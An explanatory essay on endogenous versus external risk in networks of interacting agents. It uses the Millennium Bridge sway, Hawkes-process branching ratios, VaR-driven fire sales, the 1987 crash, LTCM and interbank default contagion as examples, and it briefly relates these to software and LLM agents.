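# Endogenous and external risk in networks of interacting autonomous systems

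## What it means for risk to come from inside a system

An autonomous system, or agent, is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each action. Examples include trading programs, self-driving cars and LLM agents, which use a large language model to make decisions. Agents often share a market, a road or a computer network, so each agent's actions become part of what the others observe. A network of agents can fail because of an outside event, such as a storm that cuts the power, or because the agents react to one another in ways that amplify a small disturbance.

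The terms for this difference come mostly from finance. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) defined endogenous risk as the risk from shocks "generated and amplified within the system", and exogenous (external) risk as the risk from shocks that arrive from outside. Economists, including Danielsson and Shin, also use "endogenous" for a disturbance that began outside the system and grew inside it, so "generated or amplified" is closer to actual usage.

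Endogenous risk appears, on this account, when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect that environment. Both conditions have to hold. A farmer who covers the crops before a frost is reacting to the weather but doesn't affect it. When both conditions hold, they form a feedback loop, in which an action changes the conditions that produced it. The loop is positive if it strengthens the original change and negative if it weakens that change. The loop gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop, divided by its size before.

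### The Millennium Bridge

Danielsson and Shin's main illustration is a footbridge over the Thames in London. It opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowd, sometimes so violently that people clung to the rails. Up to 2,000 people were on it at once.

A person walking takes about two steps a second. Each step presses down on the deck and, because the legs are slightly apart, also pushes it sideways, alternately left and right. The sideways force is about 25 newtons at 1 hertz (one full cycle per second). Engineers with shaking machines found that horizontal vibration at this frequency set off the sway. Walkers' pushes need not have this effect if everyone steps independently, because one person's push to the left cancels another's to the right, and the chance that a thousand strangers fall into step is practically zero.

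The walkers were not independent, though, because they could all feel the deck. When a gust of wind moved it, they all shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. This pushed the deck further, so they had to make a bigger shift, and the sway continued after the gust had passed. Danielsson and Shin concluded that, with enough people on the bridge, the walkers were almost certain to fall into step. In later tests, the critical number of people was 156. Up to that number, each extra person added only slightly to the movement, but ten more made it rise sharply.

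Parts of this story have not held up. Arup engineers Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, whose firm designed the bridge, reported in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that the opening-day sway occurred mostly at 0.49 and 0.77 hertz, well below the 1 hertz of a normal walk. More seriously, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed almost 30 swaying bridges and found little sign that walkers fell into step with one another. In the most definitive study, about 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. They argue that walking in step is a result of the sway, and that the sway starts because people trying to keep their balance, each at their own pace, feed energy into the deck on average. Every walker removes a little of the bridge's damping, its natural tendency to come to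 rest. The critical number of walkers is the bridge's own damping divided by the amount an average walker removes.

Both of Danielsson and Shin's conditions still hold after the correction, since the walkers still react to the deck and still move it. But the correction shows that members of a system can amplify an effect without correlated behaviour, the tendency of agents to take the same action at the same time, although such behaviour can make the feedback loop stronger.

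Danielsson and Shin used roulette and poker to draw a lesson for risk managers. In roulette the bets have no effect on where the ball lands, so a patient observer can learn the odds from past spins. In poker the result depends on what the other players do. Banks' risk models, they argued, treat markets as if they were roulette. This does little harm in calm periods, when traders hold different views and their trades have little joint effect on prices, but it fails in a crisis, when the models matter most. Similarly, nobody could have learned what would happen with 170 people on the bridge by watching it on any number of quiet days with 150.

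### Triggers, amplification and two ways to fail together

Suppose someone taps a microphone that is too close to its loudspeaker. The loudspeaker plays the tap, the microphone picks it up again, and within a second or two the sound grows into a howl. The tap is the trigger, the first disturbance. The howl comes from amplification, the growth of a disturbance beyond its original size as the parts of the system respond to each other. How loud the howl gets depends on the amplifier's settings and hardly at all on the tap.

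The Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, holds that research should concentrate on amplification mechanisms because there are few of them, while there are very many triggers. Arup's engineers took a similar approach when they planned the repair of London's Millennium Bridge. They could do nothing about gusts of wind, so they added damping, mainly 37 fluid-filled dampers, to stop small movements from growing.

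The World Economic Forum's *We shouldn’t be comparing the coronavirus crisis to 2008* (2020) applies the distinction to the financial crises of 1914 and 2008. The first had an outside trigger and the second arose mainly from market participants' own doubts and sales, but in both the damage came through amplification. The article extends this to every systemic crisis on record. That pattern is less impressive than it sounds, because shocks that the financial system absorbs aren't listed as systemic crises, so the record contains mostly the shocks that grew.

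Many parts failing at once does not prove amplification either. If a row of parked bicycles is lying on the pavement, one may have fallen and knocked over its neighbour, which knocked over the next. This is a cascade, in which the failure of one part causes the failure of others. A gust may instead have blown them all down together. This is a common-mode failure, in which many parts fail for one shared reason and none causes another to fail. The bicycles look the same afterwards in both cases, but the remedies differ. Chaining one bicycle to a post can protect all those beyond it from a cascade, but in a gust it protects only the chained one.

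Zigrand (2014), in *Systems and Systemic Risk in Finance and Economics*, draws a similar distinction. Losses from a common shock are often just the sum of each member's losses, which he does not count as a property of the system. His definition of systemic risk includes the risk that the system creates through the interaction of its parts. He also recommends studying systemic fragility (a state in which a disturbance of ordinary size can disable a large part of the system) because he thinks researchers are unlikely to forecast the next trigger.

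### The arithmetic of amplification

The branching ratio, n, measures amplification among countable events such as trades, infections or component failures. It is the average number of further events that one event directly causes. It is the central quantity in the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which outside events arrive at random and every event, whatever its origin, temporarily raises the chance of more events.

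Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, derive the total step by step. Start with one seed event from outside. It causes n events on average. Each of those causes n more, which makes n² in the next generation, then n³, and so on. If n is below 1, the generations shrink and the sum is finite:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

One event in this total is the seed, and the system produced the rest. The number of events the system produced divided by the total equals n, so the branching ratio is also the share of events with an internal cause.

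| Branching ratio n | Events per seed, on average | Of which internal | Internal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The total is very sensitive to n near the top of its range. Raising n from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the damage from every seed, though it looks like a small change in how the members behave. The same series applies to a disturbance measured by size instead of count, such as a price fall, if the effects of successive rounds add up and the loop gain, which replaces n, stays constant.

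Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. In a Hawkes process with n = 0.9, about 41% of seeds trigger no further events. The average is still ten because a minority of seeds set off long chains, so a run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that n is low.

*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) works out the average rate of events when seeds arrive steadily. The rate levels off if n is below 1, grows linearly if n is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if n is above 1. Even exponential growth stays finite over any finite period, so n can exceed 1 for a while in a real system, as it does at the start of every epidemic wave, until something brings it down. On the bridge, the growth stopped because people could no longer walk properly.

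*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) states that a cascade from a single seed still dies out with certainty at n = 1, although the formula no longer gives a finite average size. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the CME futures exchange, wrongly groups n = 1 with the values above it and gives both a positive chance of a cascade that never ends. Above 1, some cascades would run for ever, but many would still die out, including a little over half at n = 1.35.

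The equality between n and the internal share holds only while n is below 1 and conditions are steady. Sornette simulated records in which n rose from 0.65 to 1.35 for a time and then fell back. Internally caused events made up 92% of the total in the median record. A share cannot exceed 100%, so a reader who took that figure for n would miss that the system had been growing out of control. (Estimating n from real data brings further difficulties of its own.)

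### Where does the system end?

Whether a risk comes from inside a system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The World Economic Forum article calls the coronavirus "purely exogenous" to the global financial system, which is fair if the system consists of banks and investors. If the system is society as a whole, the epidemic is an internal process in which each infection causes others. If it is a single bank, a panic among all the other banks is external. Richardson, in *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking*, describes how practitioners of system dynamics, a school of computer modelling founded by Jay Forrester, try to widen the boundary until it includes influences that seemed external.

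A related objection is that "endogenous" can look like an empty label if nearly every chain of events starts outside the system. Real systems receive a constant stream of small outside disturbances. Sornette, in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*, asks how anyone could be fully confident that an extreme event came from a system's own organisation rather than from an outside shock. Sornette and Helmstetter, in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*, allow that even the shocks they label endogenous may build up from many small external fluctuations.

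Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, accept that the seeds are external. They divide a fall in prices into a part that reflects the bad news and a part that comes from the market's reaction, chiefly forced selling. In formal models, the second part can be many times larger than the first. Similarly, in the branching model with n = 0.9, nine events in ten are internal even though every chain begins with an external seed. This seems a good answer to the objection about seeds, but it is weaker evidence of how large the internal part is in actual markets, because the estimates of its size come from models.

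The boundary problem is harder to resolve. Forrester's rule was to draw the boundary around the fewest components that can produce the behaviour in question. For the bridge, those are the deck and the walkers; the wind is left out because the bridge sways without it. The rule still leaves room for dispute, and critics attacked Forrester's model of urban decay for leaving out the suburbs. A figure for the internal share therefore means little unless the boundary is stated.

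Once the boundary is fixed, the share of the damage that comes from inside the system is the extra damage caused by the members' reactions, divided by the total damage. The extra damage is the total minus what the same trigger would have done if the members had not reacted to it or to one another. We can observe that hypothetical damage only in an experiment where someone can switch the reactions off.

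### Why software agents qualify

Agents meet the condition about reacting by definition, because an agent is something that observes and acts. Whether they affect what other agents observe depends on where they operate. A thousand robot vacuum cleaners in separate flats don't influence one another, but pricing programs in the same marketplace do, because each program's price is an input to its rivals.

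Software can act faster than a crowd of pedestrians. A program can complete a round of observing and acting in milliseconds, and an LLM agent may need seconds or minutes but can act at any hour. In the simplest version of Sornette's model, the growth rate above the threshold is (n − 1) divided by the typical delay between an event and the events it causes. With n = 1.35, activity eventually doubles about every two delays. People have time to notice and step in if the delay is a day, but probably not if it is a second. Speed alone does not change n, but it can prevent people from intervening to bring n back down.

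The other difference is that autonomous systems can share a design. Pedestrians have similar reflexes but differ in weight, pace and nerve, whereas copies of one program can have the same code, training data and thresholds. A flaw in that design can cause a common-mode failure, in which many copies fail in the same way even without interacting. Similar reactions can also strengthen a feedback loop. Danielsson and Shin quote a press report on banks whose similar risk models could lead them all to sell the same things at the same time. The Systemic Risk Centre points out that the same event ordinarily leads some people to buy and others to sell, which cancels out the shock. Near-identical agents have less of that protection. Variety does not guarantee stability, however. The walkers whom Belykh and colleagues describe were out of step with one another and still moved the bridge, because on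 average each person's effort to stay upright added to the sway.

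## Theory: how risk limits and forced selling amplify a price fall

Traders in a financial market react to an asset's price, and their reactions move it, just as pedestrians on the Millennium Bridge reacted to the deck and moved it. When the price falls, traders who own the asset lose money. The loss brings some of them closer to a limit on the risk they may take, so they sell. Their sales push the price down again, causing more losses and more sales. Economists call such hurried selling, at whatever price buyers will pay, a fire sale.

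Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of Prices*, trace the loop to two roles of prices. A price reflects what an asset is worth, and a change in it also forces some people to act. Shoppers tend to buy more coffee when it gets cheaper, which holds the price up. But a trader at a risk limit has to sell as an asset's price falls, which pushes it down further.

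### The loop in numbers

An investor holds assets of 100, paid for with 10 of the investor's own money (equity) and a loan of 90. The investor keeps leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, at ten. A 1% price fall reduces the assets to 99. The loan is still 90, so equity drops to 9. That supports assets of only 90, so the investor has to sell 9.

Suppose each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05%. Selling 9 units then lowers it by 0.45%, which causes a new loss of 0.405 on the remaining holdings of 90. The first loss was 1, so the loop gain is 0.405. The new loss forces another sale nine times its size, and so on. If the gain stays the same in every round, the total loss is 1/(1 − 0.405), or about 1.7, times the first loss.

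The gain here is the units sold per unit lost, times the price impact of each unit sold, times the holdings, or 9 × 0.0005 × 90. Doubling the price impact doubles the gain to about 0.8 but roughly triples the total loss, to about 5 times the initial loss. The gain reaches 1 when each unit sold lowers the price by 1/810, or about 0.12%.

These figures are approximate because they are based on fixed holdings of 90. The holdings actually shrink with every sale, so each new price fall affects a smaller position. The last column of the table accounts for this.

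| Price impact per unit sold | Loop gain at the start | Total loss, holdings fixed at 90 | Total loss, holdings shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.41 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.10% | 0.81 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.12% | 1.00 | no finite total | 4.9 |

The approximation hardly matters when the gain is low, but it overstates the amplification considerably when the gain is near 1, because selling lowers the gain. Even so, an investor who starts at the threshold loses about half of their equity when the price falls by 1%.

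Danielsson (2024), in lecture slides for *Global Financial Systems*, gives a similar example with leverage of five. The price drops from $10 to $9, and the bank's own selling pushes it down to $8.49, so a 10% fall becomes a 15% fall.

### A model in which volatility is an outcome

Many banks limit their risk using value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. If a bank must hold equity at least equal to its VaR, its maximum leverage is 1 divided by its VaR per dollar of assets. The maximum is ten when VaR is 10 cents per dollar, and five when it is 20 cents.

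This gives the bank a second reason to sell when prices fall. Suppose the 1% fall in the example also makes the market look more volatile, so measured VaR rises from 10% to 11%. The remaining equity of 9 then supports assets of about 82 instead of 90, and the forced sale grows from 9 to about 17.

Big trading firms seem to behave this way. Adrian and Shin found that the firms' leverage is high in booms and low in busts, and that the VaR figures they disclose help explain the pattern. This is evidence for the half of the loop that runs from measured risk to buying and selling, but it doesn't show how far the selling moves prices.

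Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*, built both halves into one model. It has two groups of investors. Value investors, such as households and pension funds, buy more when the price drops below what they think the asset is worth. Random changes in their demand are the only outside disturbance. Active traders, such as banks, want the highest expected return and don't mind risk at all, but they have to obey a VaR limit. Any caution they show therefore comes from the limit and not from fear. (A program with the same limit would trade in the same way.)

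The limit has a shadow price, which is the extra expected profit a trader could earn if the limit were one unit looser. Mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier. It enters the formula for how much of a single risky asset the traders hold:

holdings = capital × (expected return − safe return) / (α² × shadow price × variance of returns)

Here α is the number of standard deviations of loss that the capital must cover. A risk-averse investor would use the same formula, with a measure of risk aversion in place of α² × shadow price. So when the shadow price rises, traders act as if they had become more risk-averse, although their preferences haven't changed. It rises for all traders at once, because it depends on market-wide returns and volatility, not on any one trader's capital. Danielsson and colleagues use this to explain why "risk appetite" seems to vanish across a whole market within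 days.

Ordinary risk models treat volatility, the typical size of price movements, as a fact about the world to be estimated. In this model it is an outcome. The traders' forecast of volatility determines how much they hold, and their holdings determine how far the price moves after a disturbance. Danielsson and colleagues solve for the forecast that comes true. With a single risky asset, it satisfies

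σ = s + (V / α²δ) × (σ + V × dσ/dV)

where σ is the actual volatility, s is the volatility that outside disturbances would produce without the traders, V is the traders' total capital and δ measures how strongly value investors respond to a cheap price. Everything after the plus sign comes from the traders. The first term in the last bracket arises because gains and losses change how much the limit lets them hold, and the second because volatility itself changes as their capital does.

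When traders have almost no capital, they are too small to affect volatility, and σ is close to s. As their capital grows, volatility rises to a peak and then declines, eventually falling below s, because rich traders absorb disturbances. In the published example, s is 45% and the formula gives a peak volatility of about 67%. In these terms, a financial crisis happens when well-capitalised traders lose capital and volatility rises back towards its peak.

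The formula implies that the peak is always about 1.5 times s, whatever values the other quantities take. A disturbance can therefore move the price at most about 1.5 times as far as it would without the traders, which corresponds to a loop gain of about a third. This amplification is real but moderate, so the much larger feedback that Danielsson and colleagues attribute to formal models must come from other versions of the model.

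A model also makes it possible to compare prices with and without the traders, which real markets rarely allow. Danielsson and colleagues ran the same sequence of disturbances both ways, and the price rose much higher and then crashed further when the traders were present.

When traders hold several assets, their selling also links the prices of otherwise unrelated assets. A loss on one asset tightens the limit on the whole portfolio, so traders sell the others too. Losses can then spread through prices between firms that have never dealt with one another, whereas defaults on debts spread only between firms linked by a contract.

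### Perceived and actual risk

Risk managers usually estimate VaR from recent prices. Danielsson calls the result perceived risk and contrasts it with actual risk, which includes how traders would affect one another after a shock. The two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a long calm halves the VaR in the worked example from 10% to 5%. The investor's equity of 10 now supports assets of 200 instead of 100. If each unit sold still lowers the price by 0.05%, the loop gain rises from 0.4 to about 1.5. A small shock is now far more dangerous, even though perceived risk has halved. Past prices don't reveal this danger, because nobody has yet had to sell. The investor's purchases may even have made prices rise more smoothly. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, made the general point in 2000 that it may be better to think of risk as growing in booms and materialising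 in recessions.

Once a crash begins, its price movements enter the risk estimates and perceived risk rises sharply. Risk limits then tighten when traders are least able to meet them. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that standard risk models underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis.

This conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their main model, in which traders forecast volatility correctly. It needs the further assumption that firms extrapolate from the recent past. The model does show that even a correct forecast can mislead. A VaR figure covers the next few days, which a trader with ample capital may rightly expect to be quiet. It doesn't measure how volatile the market would become if that capital were gone.

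### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 23%. Many economists have blamed portfolio insurance, a trading strategy that also sells when prices fall, though it has no VaR limit.

Funds used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. It imitates a put option, which is the right to sell an asset at an agreed price. A put option gains value at an increasing rate as the asset's price falls. To match those gains without buying the option, a fund has to sell shares or share futures after every fall and buy them back after every rise. Danielsson and Shin call this a "sell cheap, buy dear" strategy.

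One estimate puts the sum under formal portfolio insurance at about $100 billion, or 3% of the market. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, an account by a member of the official inquiry, gives $60–90 billion. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October 1987, the market fell by about 10%. Under their formulas, the portfolio insurers should have sold about $12 billion, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had about $8 billion to sell when trading opened on Monday. The official inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), concluded that other institutions had sold because they expected the insurers to sell.

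Critics replied that portfolio insurers sold too little to explain the fall. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, calculated that the insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of the market. They doubted that such sales could lower prices by 20%. The usual rule of thumb is that selling 1% of the shares lowers the price by at most 1%.

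Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, tested the rule against a different estimate of price impact. They measured how far about 400,000 large orders for individual American shares, placed between 2001 and 2005, moved prices. To scale the result up to the whole market, they assumed that price impact depends on how fast new trading decisions arrive. They estimated that these arrive about 225 times as fast in the whole market as in a typical smaller stock, so an order for 5% of a day's trading in the whole market is much larger than the percentage suggests.

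Portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion over four days, during a week in which the Dow fell 32%. The conventional rule predicts that those sales would lower prices by 0.63%, while Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts 16.8%. Taken at face value, the first estimate attributes about 2% of the crash to the insurers' selling, and the second attributes about half. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed price impact of the sales, which nobody can observe directly.

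The loop gain also depends on the assumed price impact. The formulas required $1.2 billion of sales for each 1% fall. If each billion lowered the market by 1.2%, as Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures imply, the gain would have been about 1.5 if the insurers had sold as much as their formulas required, and about 0.5 at the pace they managed before the weekend. On the conventional rule, it would have been about 0.05, so the selling would have barely amplified the fall.

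The newer estimate seems more accurate, though it extrapolates a long way from single shares in calmer years. It was close for the French bank Société Générale's emergency sales in January 2008, predicting a fall of 10.8% against an actual 9.4%, but for the crash of 1929 it predicted 46% against an actual 25%. Kyle had also worked for the 1988 task force, so he may have had a stake in this answer, as Leland and Rubinstein had in the other.

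*Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors* (Shiller, 1988) made a different objection, that selling after a loss is an old habit and funds that bought portfolio insurance might have sold anyway. In a survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors had some policy of selling to stop losses, and only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. Shiller put more weight on investors' state of mind. About a third of individual investors and half of the institutions had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days before, and when prices dropped, many thought another such crash was starting. Shiller admitted that nobody had measured such states of mind well enough to establish this. If this explanation is right, falling prices still led to more selling, but by different investors.

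Finance professors Merton Miller and Richard Roll looked for an outside cause in economic news, but it is hard to find news that was big enough. The Bank of England's *The equity market crash* (1988) dates the downturn to 6 October and links it to a modest tightening of German monetary policy. The task force pointed to a poor trade figure and a proposed tax on takeovers. But when Shiller's survey asked investors what other news had mattered to them, none of the 605 individuals and only three of the 284 institutions named the tax proposal.

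A better argument for the critics is that the crash was international. According to Roll's figures, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*, shares fell 21.6% in the United States and 22.1% in Britain, where portfolio insurance was much less common. A Los Angeles Times (1988) article concluded from London's experience that regulators should worry less about portfolio insurance. But the article also reports that American prices were more volatile than British or Japanese ones during the crash, although all three had been similarly volatile that summer. British investors may also have been reacting to the fall in New York.

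### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a type of private investment fund. It found pairs of similar assets with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. The profit on each pair was tiny, so the fund needed to borrow heavily. In September 1997 it had $6.7 billion of capital and assets worth about 19 times that. According to Danielsson, its VaR implied that the chance of losing all its capital within a year was less than one in a billion billion.

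Success attracted imitators, including the trading desks of large banks. Their purchases narrowed the price gaps, which reduced everyone's profit, and traders responded by borrowing more. Danielsson and Shin date the reversal roughly to 6 July 1998, when the investment bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its desk for such trades. As firms closed these positions, the cheap assets became cheaper and the expensive ones more expensive, causing losses for everyone who still held the same positions. Lenders then made margin calls (demands for more collateral), and borrowers who couldn't pay had to sell as well.

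Unlike the investor in the worked example, LTCM didn't cut its positions in step with its early losses, and its leverage rose to 31. Russia defaulted on its debt on 17 August, and the selling became widespread. LTCM's capital fell from $2.3 billion to $600 million in the first three weeks of September, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, organised a $3.625 billion rescue.

The mechanism fits the theory well, but it is hard to measure how much of the damage it caused. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the case out because no data exist on how much the funds sold. The most suggestive evidence comes from Danielsson, who notes that LTCM's largest bet, that share prices would become less volatile, eventually paid off for the firms that had rescued it. This would be expected if forced selling had pushed prices too far, though a recovery can have other causes.

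### Buyers with spare capital

A forced sale moves the price less when buyers are more eager. If newcomers in the worked example take half of the sales at the going price, the price impact halves. A gain of 0.8 drops back to 0.4, and the total loss falls from about 5 times the first loss to 1.7 times. In the Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand model, a larger δ also weakens the amplification, because it shrinks the part of volatility that comes from the traders. The traders can steady the market when they have enough capital. Danielsson and colleagues plot the traders' demand at three levels of capital. At the lowest level the traders sell as the price falls, and at the highest they buy.

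Spare capital helps only if its owners are willing to buy, and heavy selling may make them suspect that the sellers have information they lack. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* cites a 1990 model by Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland in which portfolio insurance on just 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall if other investors are completely unaware of the insurance. Miller thought that announcing the insurers' sales in advance might have brought in buyers sooner in 1987.

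A common criticism of bank regulators is that they long assumed a system of prudent banks would itself be prudent. Danielsson and colleagues call this a fallacy of composition, because a sale that makes one bank safer lowers the value of what the others hold. This is the case for relaxing risk limits in a crisis. But risk limits don't inevitably harm the system. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* (Samiri, 2024) models an economy in which a VaR rule amplifies shocks but, under certain circumstances, softens the effect of loan defaults on banks. In a model by Danielsson and Zigrand, a VaR limit makes a systemic crisis less likely because it stops banks from taking risks at one another's expense.

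Danielsson and Shin give a simpler condition. A trader's prudence has little effect on others when the trader is small relative to the market, or when the active traders hold diverse positions. Having different kinds of traders is not enough if they hold similar positions. In 1998 hedge funds, banks and some industrial companies had all borrowed cheaply in yen to buy dollar assets. The dollar weakened gradually from mid-August, then plunged from 131 yen to 112 on 7 and 8 October, apparently because many of them were rushing to buy back yen at once.

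## Theory: how failures spread through a network

Failures can spread through prices, as in a fire sale, or along direct links, such as a loan between two banks, a message between two programs or a cable between two power stations. For direct links, most of the theory uses one of three rules: a failed member leaves its creditors unpaid, a member fails once enough of its neighbours have, or a failed member's load shifts to the survivors and overloads them. Extra links can stop a cascade under one rule and carry it further under another.

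### Unpaid debts

What a bank can pay depends on what it receives from other banks. Their payments depend on what they receive, and the chain may lead back to the first bank. In 2001 the economists Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe showed how to work out all the payments at once. In the version that Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, use, the payments have to satisfy

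pᵢ = min{ dᵢ , max(0, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ) }

for every bank i. Here pᵢ is what the bank pays, dᵢ is what it owes, cᵢ is the value of its outside assets after a shock, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. In words, a bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise hands over everything it has, with the same fraction for each creditor. Economists call the solution the clearing payments. There is only one solution if every bank owes money to someone outside the network, either directly or through a chain of debts.

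In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a large bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four small banks, so its net worth is 10. If its assets lose 80, it has 70 left to cover debts of 140 and pays each creditor half of what it owes them. Each small bank then receives 5 instead of 10, which reduces its net worth from 5 to zero but doesn't bankrupt it. A loss of more than 80 bankrupts all five banks.

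### Four banks, three arrangements

Take four equal banks, A to D. Each owes 36 to other banks, and other banks owe it 36. Each has a buffer of 10, which is the income it has left after paying its depositors, who come first. A bad investment costs A 35. The buffer covers 10 of this, so A cannot pay 25 of the 36 it owes.

If every bank lends equally to all the others, then B, C and D each lose a third of 25, or about 8.3. Their buffers cover this, so only A fails.

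In a ring, A owes all 36 of its debt to B, B owes C, C owes D, and D owes A. B loses 25 when A defaults. B's buffer absorbs 10 of that loss, so B pays C 15 less than it owes. C's buffer also absorbs 10, so C pays D 5 less than it owes. D survives the loss of 5, so three banks fail: A, B and C.

A and B owe each other money, as do C and D, but neither pair owes the other anything. B loses 25 and fails, while C and D lose nothing. B then pays A less than it owes, and because A was relying on that money, A ends up paying B nothing. The clearing payments account for this feedback, which a single pass down the chain of debts would miss.

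Suppose A loses 46 instead, so it can pay nothing even if the others pay it in full. When every bank lends to every other, B, C and D now lose at least 12 each, more than their buffers, so all four banks fail. All four also fail in the ring. In the pairs, two banks still fail.

| Arrangement | Banks that fail if A loses 35 | Loss to A's depositors | Banks that fail if A loses 46 | Loss to A's depositors |
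|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 15 | 2 | 26 |
| Ring | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proved a general version of this result. It compares networks of any size in which all banks have equal and fairly large interbank debts and one bank suffers a loss. The threshold is the number of banks multiplied by each bank's buffer, which comes to 40 in the example. If the loss is below the threshold, the network in which every bank lends to every other is the safest and the ring is the most dangerous. If the loss is above it, both are as dangerous as a network can be, and a network of weakly linked groups is safer.

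The switch is sudden. When every bank lends to every other, a loss of 39 bankrupts only A, but a loss of 41 bankrupts all four. The switch is more gradual if banks in trouble can recover money by selling parts of their projects. The threshold is lower when several banks have losses at once. If two of the four are hit, it falls to a loss of 20 at each.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the result by two things that absorb losses. The first is the other banks' buffers, which links make available to the bank in trouble. The second is that bank's depositors, who lose money only when the buffers within reach are exhausted. Separate pairs protect C and D by leaving more of the loss with A's depositors, who lose 26 instead of 6. The pairs are therefore safer when measured by bank failures, but not when measured by losses to A's depositors.

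The economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale found the favourable half of this result in 2000, also with four banks. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) describes their model as one in which the banks hold deposits with one another as insurance against sudden withdrawals, and the insurance works best when all of them are connected. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England suggested in 2009 that dense financial networks are "robust yet fragile", meaning that their links absorb shocks within a certain range but spread them beyond it.

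Researchers also use the phrase in another sense, where the outcome depends on where a shock lands, not its size. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, concluded that contagion can be unlikely but still spread extremely widely when it occurs. Sasidevan and Bertschinger (2019), in *Systemic Risk*, explain why this happens among banks linked at random. If banks have fewer than one link each on average, the network is fragmented and no failure spreads far. Adding links at first makes contagion more likely because they join the fragments. Past a certain point, more links make contagion less likely because each lender bears a smaller share of any one loss. But if a cascade takes hold in a dense network, many banks lose money on several failed borrowers at once, and most of the system fails.

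### How much damage do defaults add?

Clearing payments spread a loss without adding to it. In the four-bank example, the losses of the banks and depositors always add up to A's original loss of 35 or 46, however the banks are linked. A failure adds to the total only if it destroys something of value, for example through legal fees or projects that the failed bank abandons half-finished.

Glasserman and Young estimated how much the links between financial institutions add to the losses from a shock. They compared a network of institutions with an otherwise identical system without the links, in which each institution had a fictitious outside asset or debt to keep its net worth the same. They applied the same shocks to both systems and used the difference in losses to measure the damage the network adds through defaults. The difference was modest under a wide range of assumptions about the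 shocks. They also found conditions under which a group of banks is more likely to fail from direct hits to its own assets than from contagion. Contagion is most dangerous when the first bank to fail is large, has borrowed heavily relative to its capital and owes much of the money to other financial institutions. Bankruptcy costs raise the losses appreciably only if they are very large.

*Mapping systemic risk* (Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues, 2014) presents a model with a similar result. When net worth is 3% of assets and half of all assets are easy to sell, a lender to the failed bank fails only if it has about ten links or fewer. For most realistic values, failures barely spread beyond the failed bank's immediate lenders.

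Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model has no outside creditors who are paid first, as depositors are in the four-bank example. This omission limits the size of the shock, and therefore contagion. The objection is fair, since the damage in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is greatest when the shock is large.

More importantly, default is only one way for trouble to spread, as Glasserman and Young themselves point out. Banks that lose money may resort to fire sales. Lenders may refuse to renew short-term loans (a funding run). A loan to a shaky bank loses market value before the bank misses a payment. According to Basel Committee figures that Glasserman and Young cite, about two-thirds of the losses attributed to the credit risk of trading partners in 2007–2009 came from such markdowns and only a third from defaults.

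Glasserman and Young's survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2016) describes two failures of 2008 that fit this reply. The insurer AIG had sold banks guarantees against losses on pools of mortgages and other assets. Most of the pools may never have lost enough to require a payout, but a payout became more likely, so the banks demanded collateral that AIG didn't have. The American government paid the banks. This was the closest the crisis came to a default cascade, and nobody knows how far it would have spread without the rescue. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the direct loss forced one money-market fund to close. Investors then pulled their money out of other money-market funds, including some that had lent nothing to Lehman.

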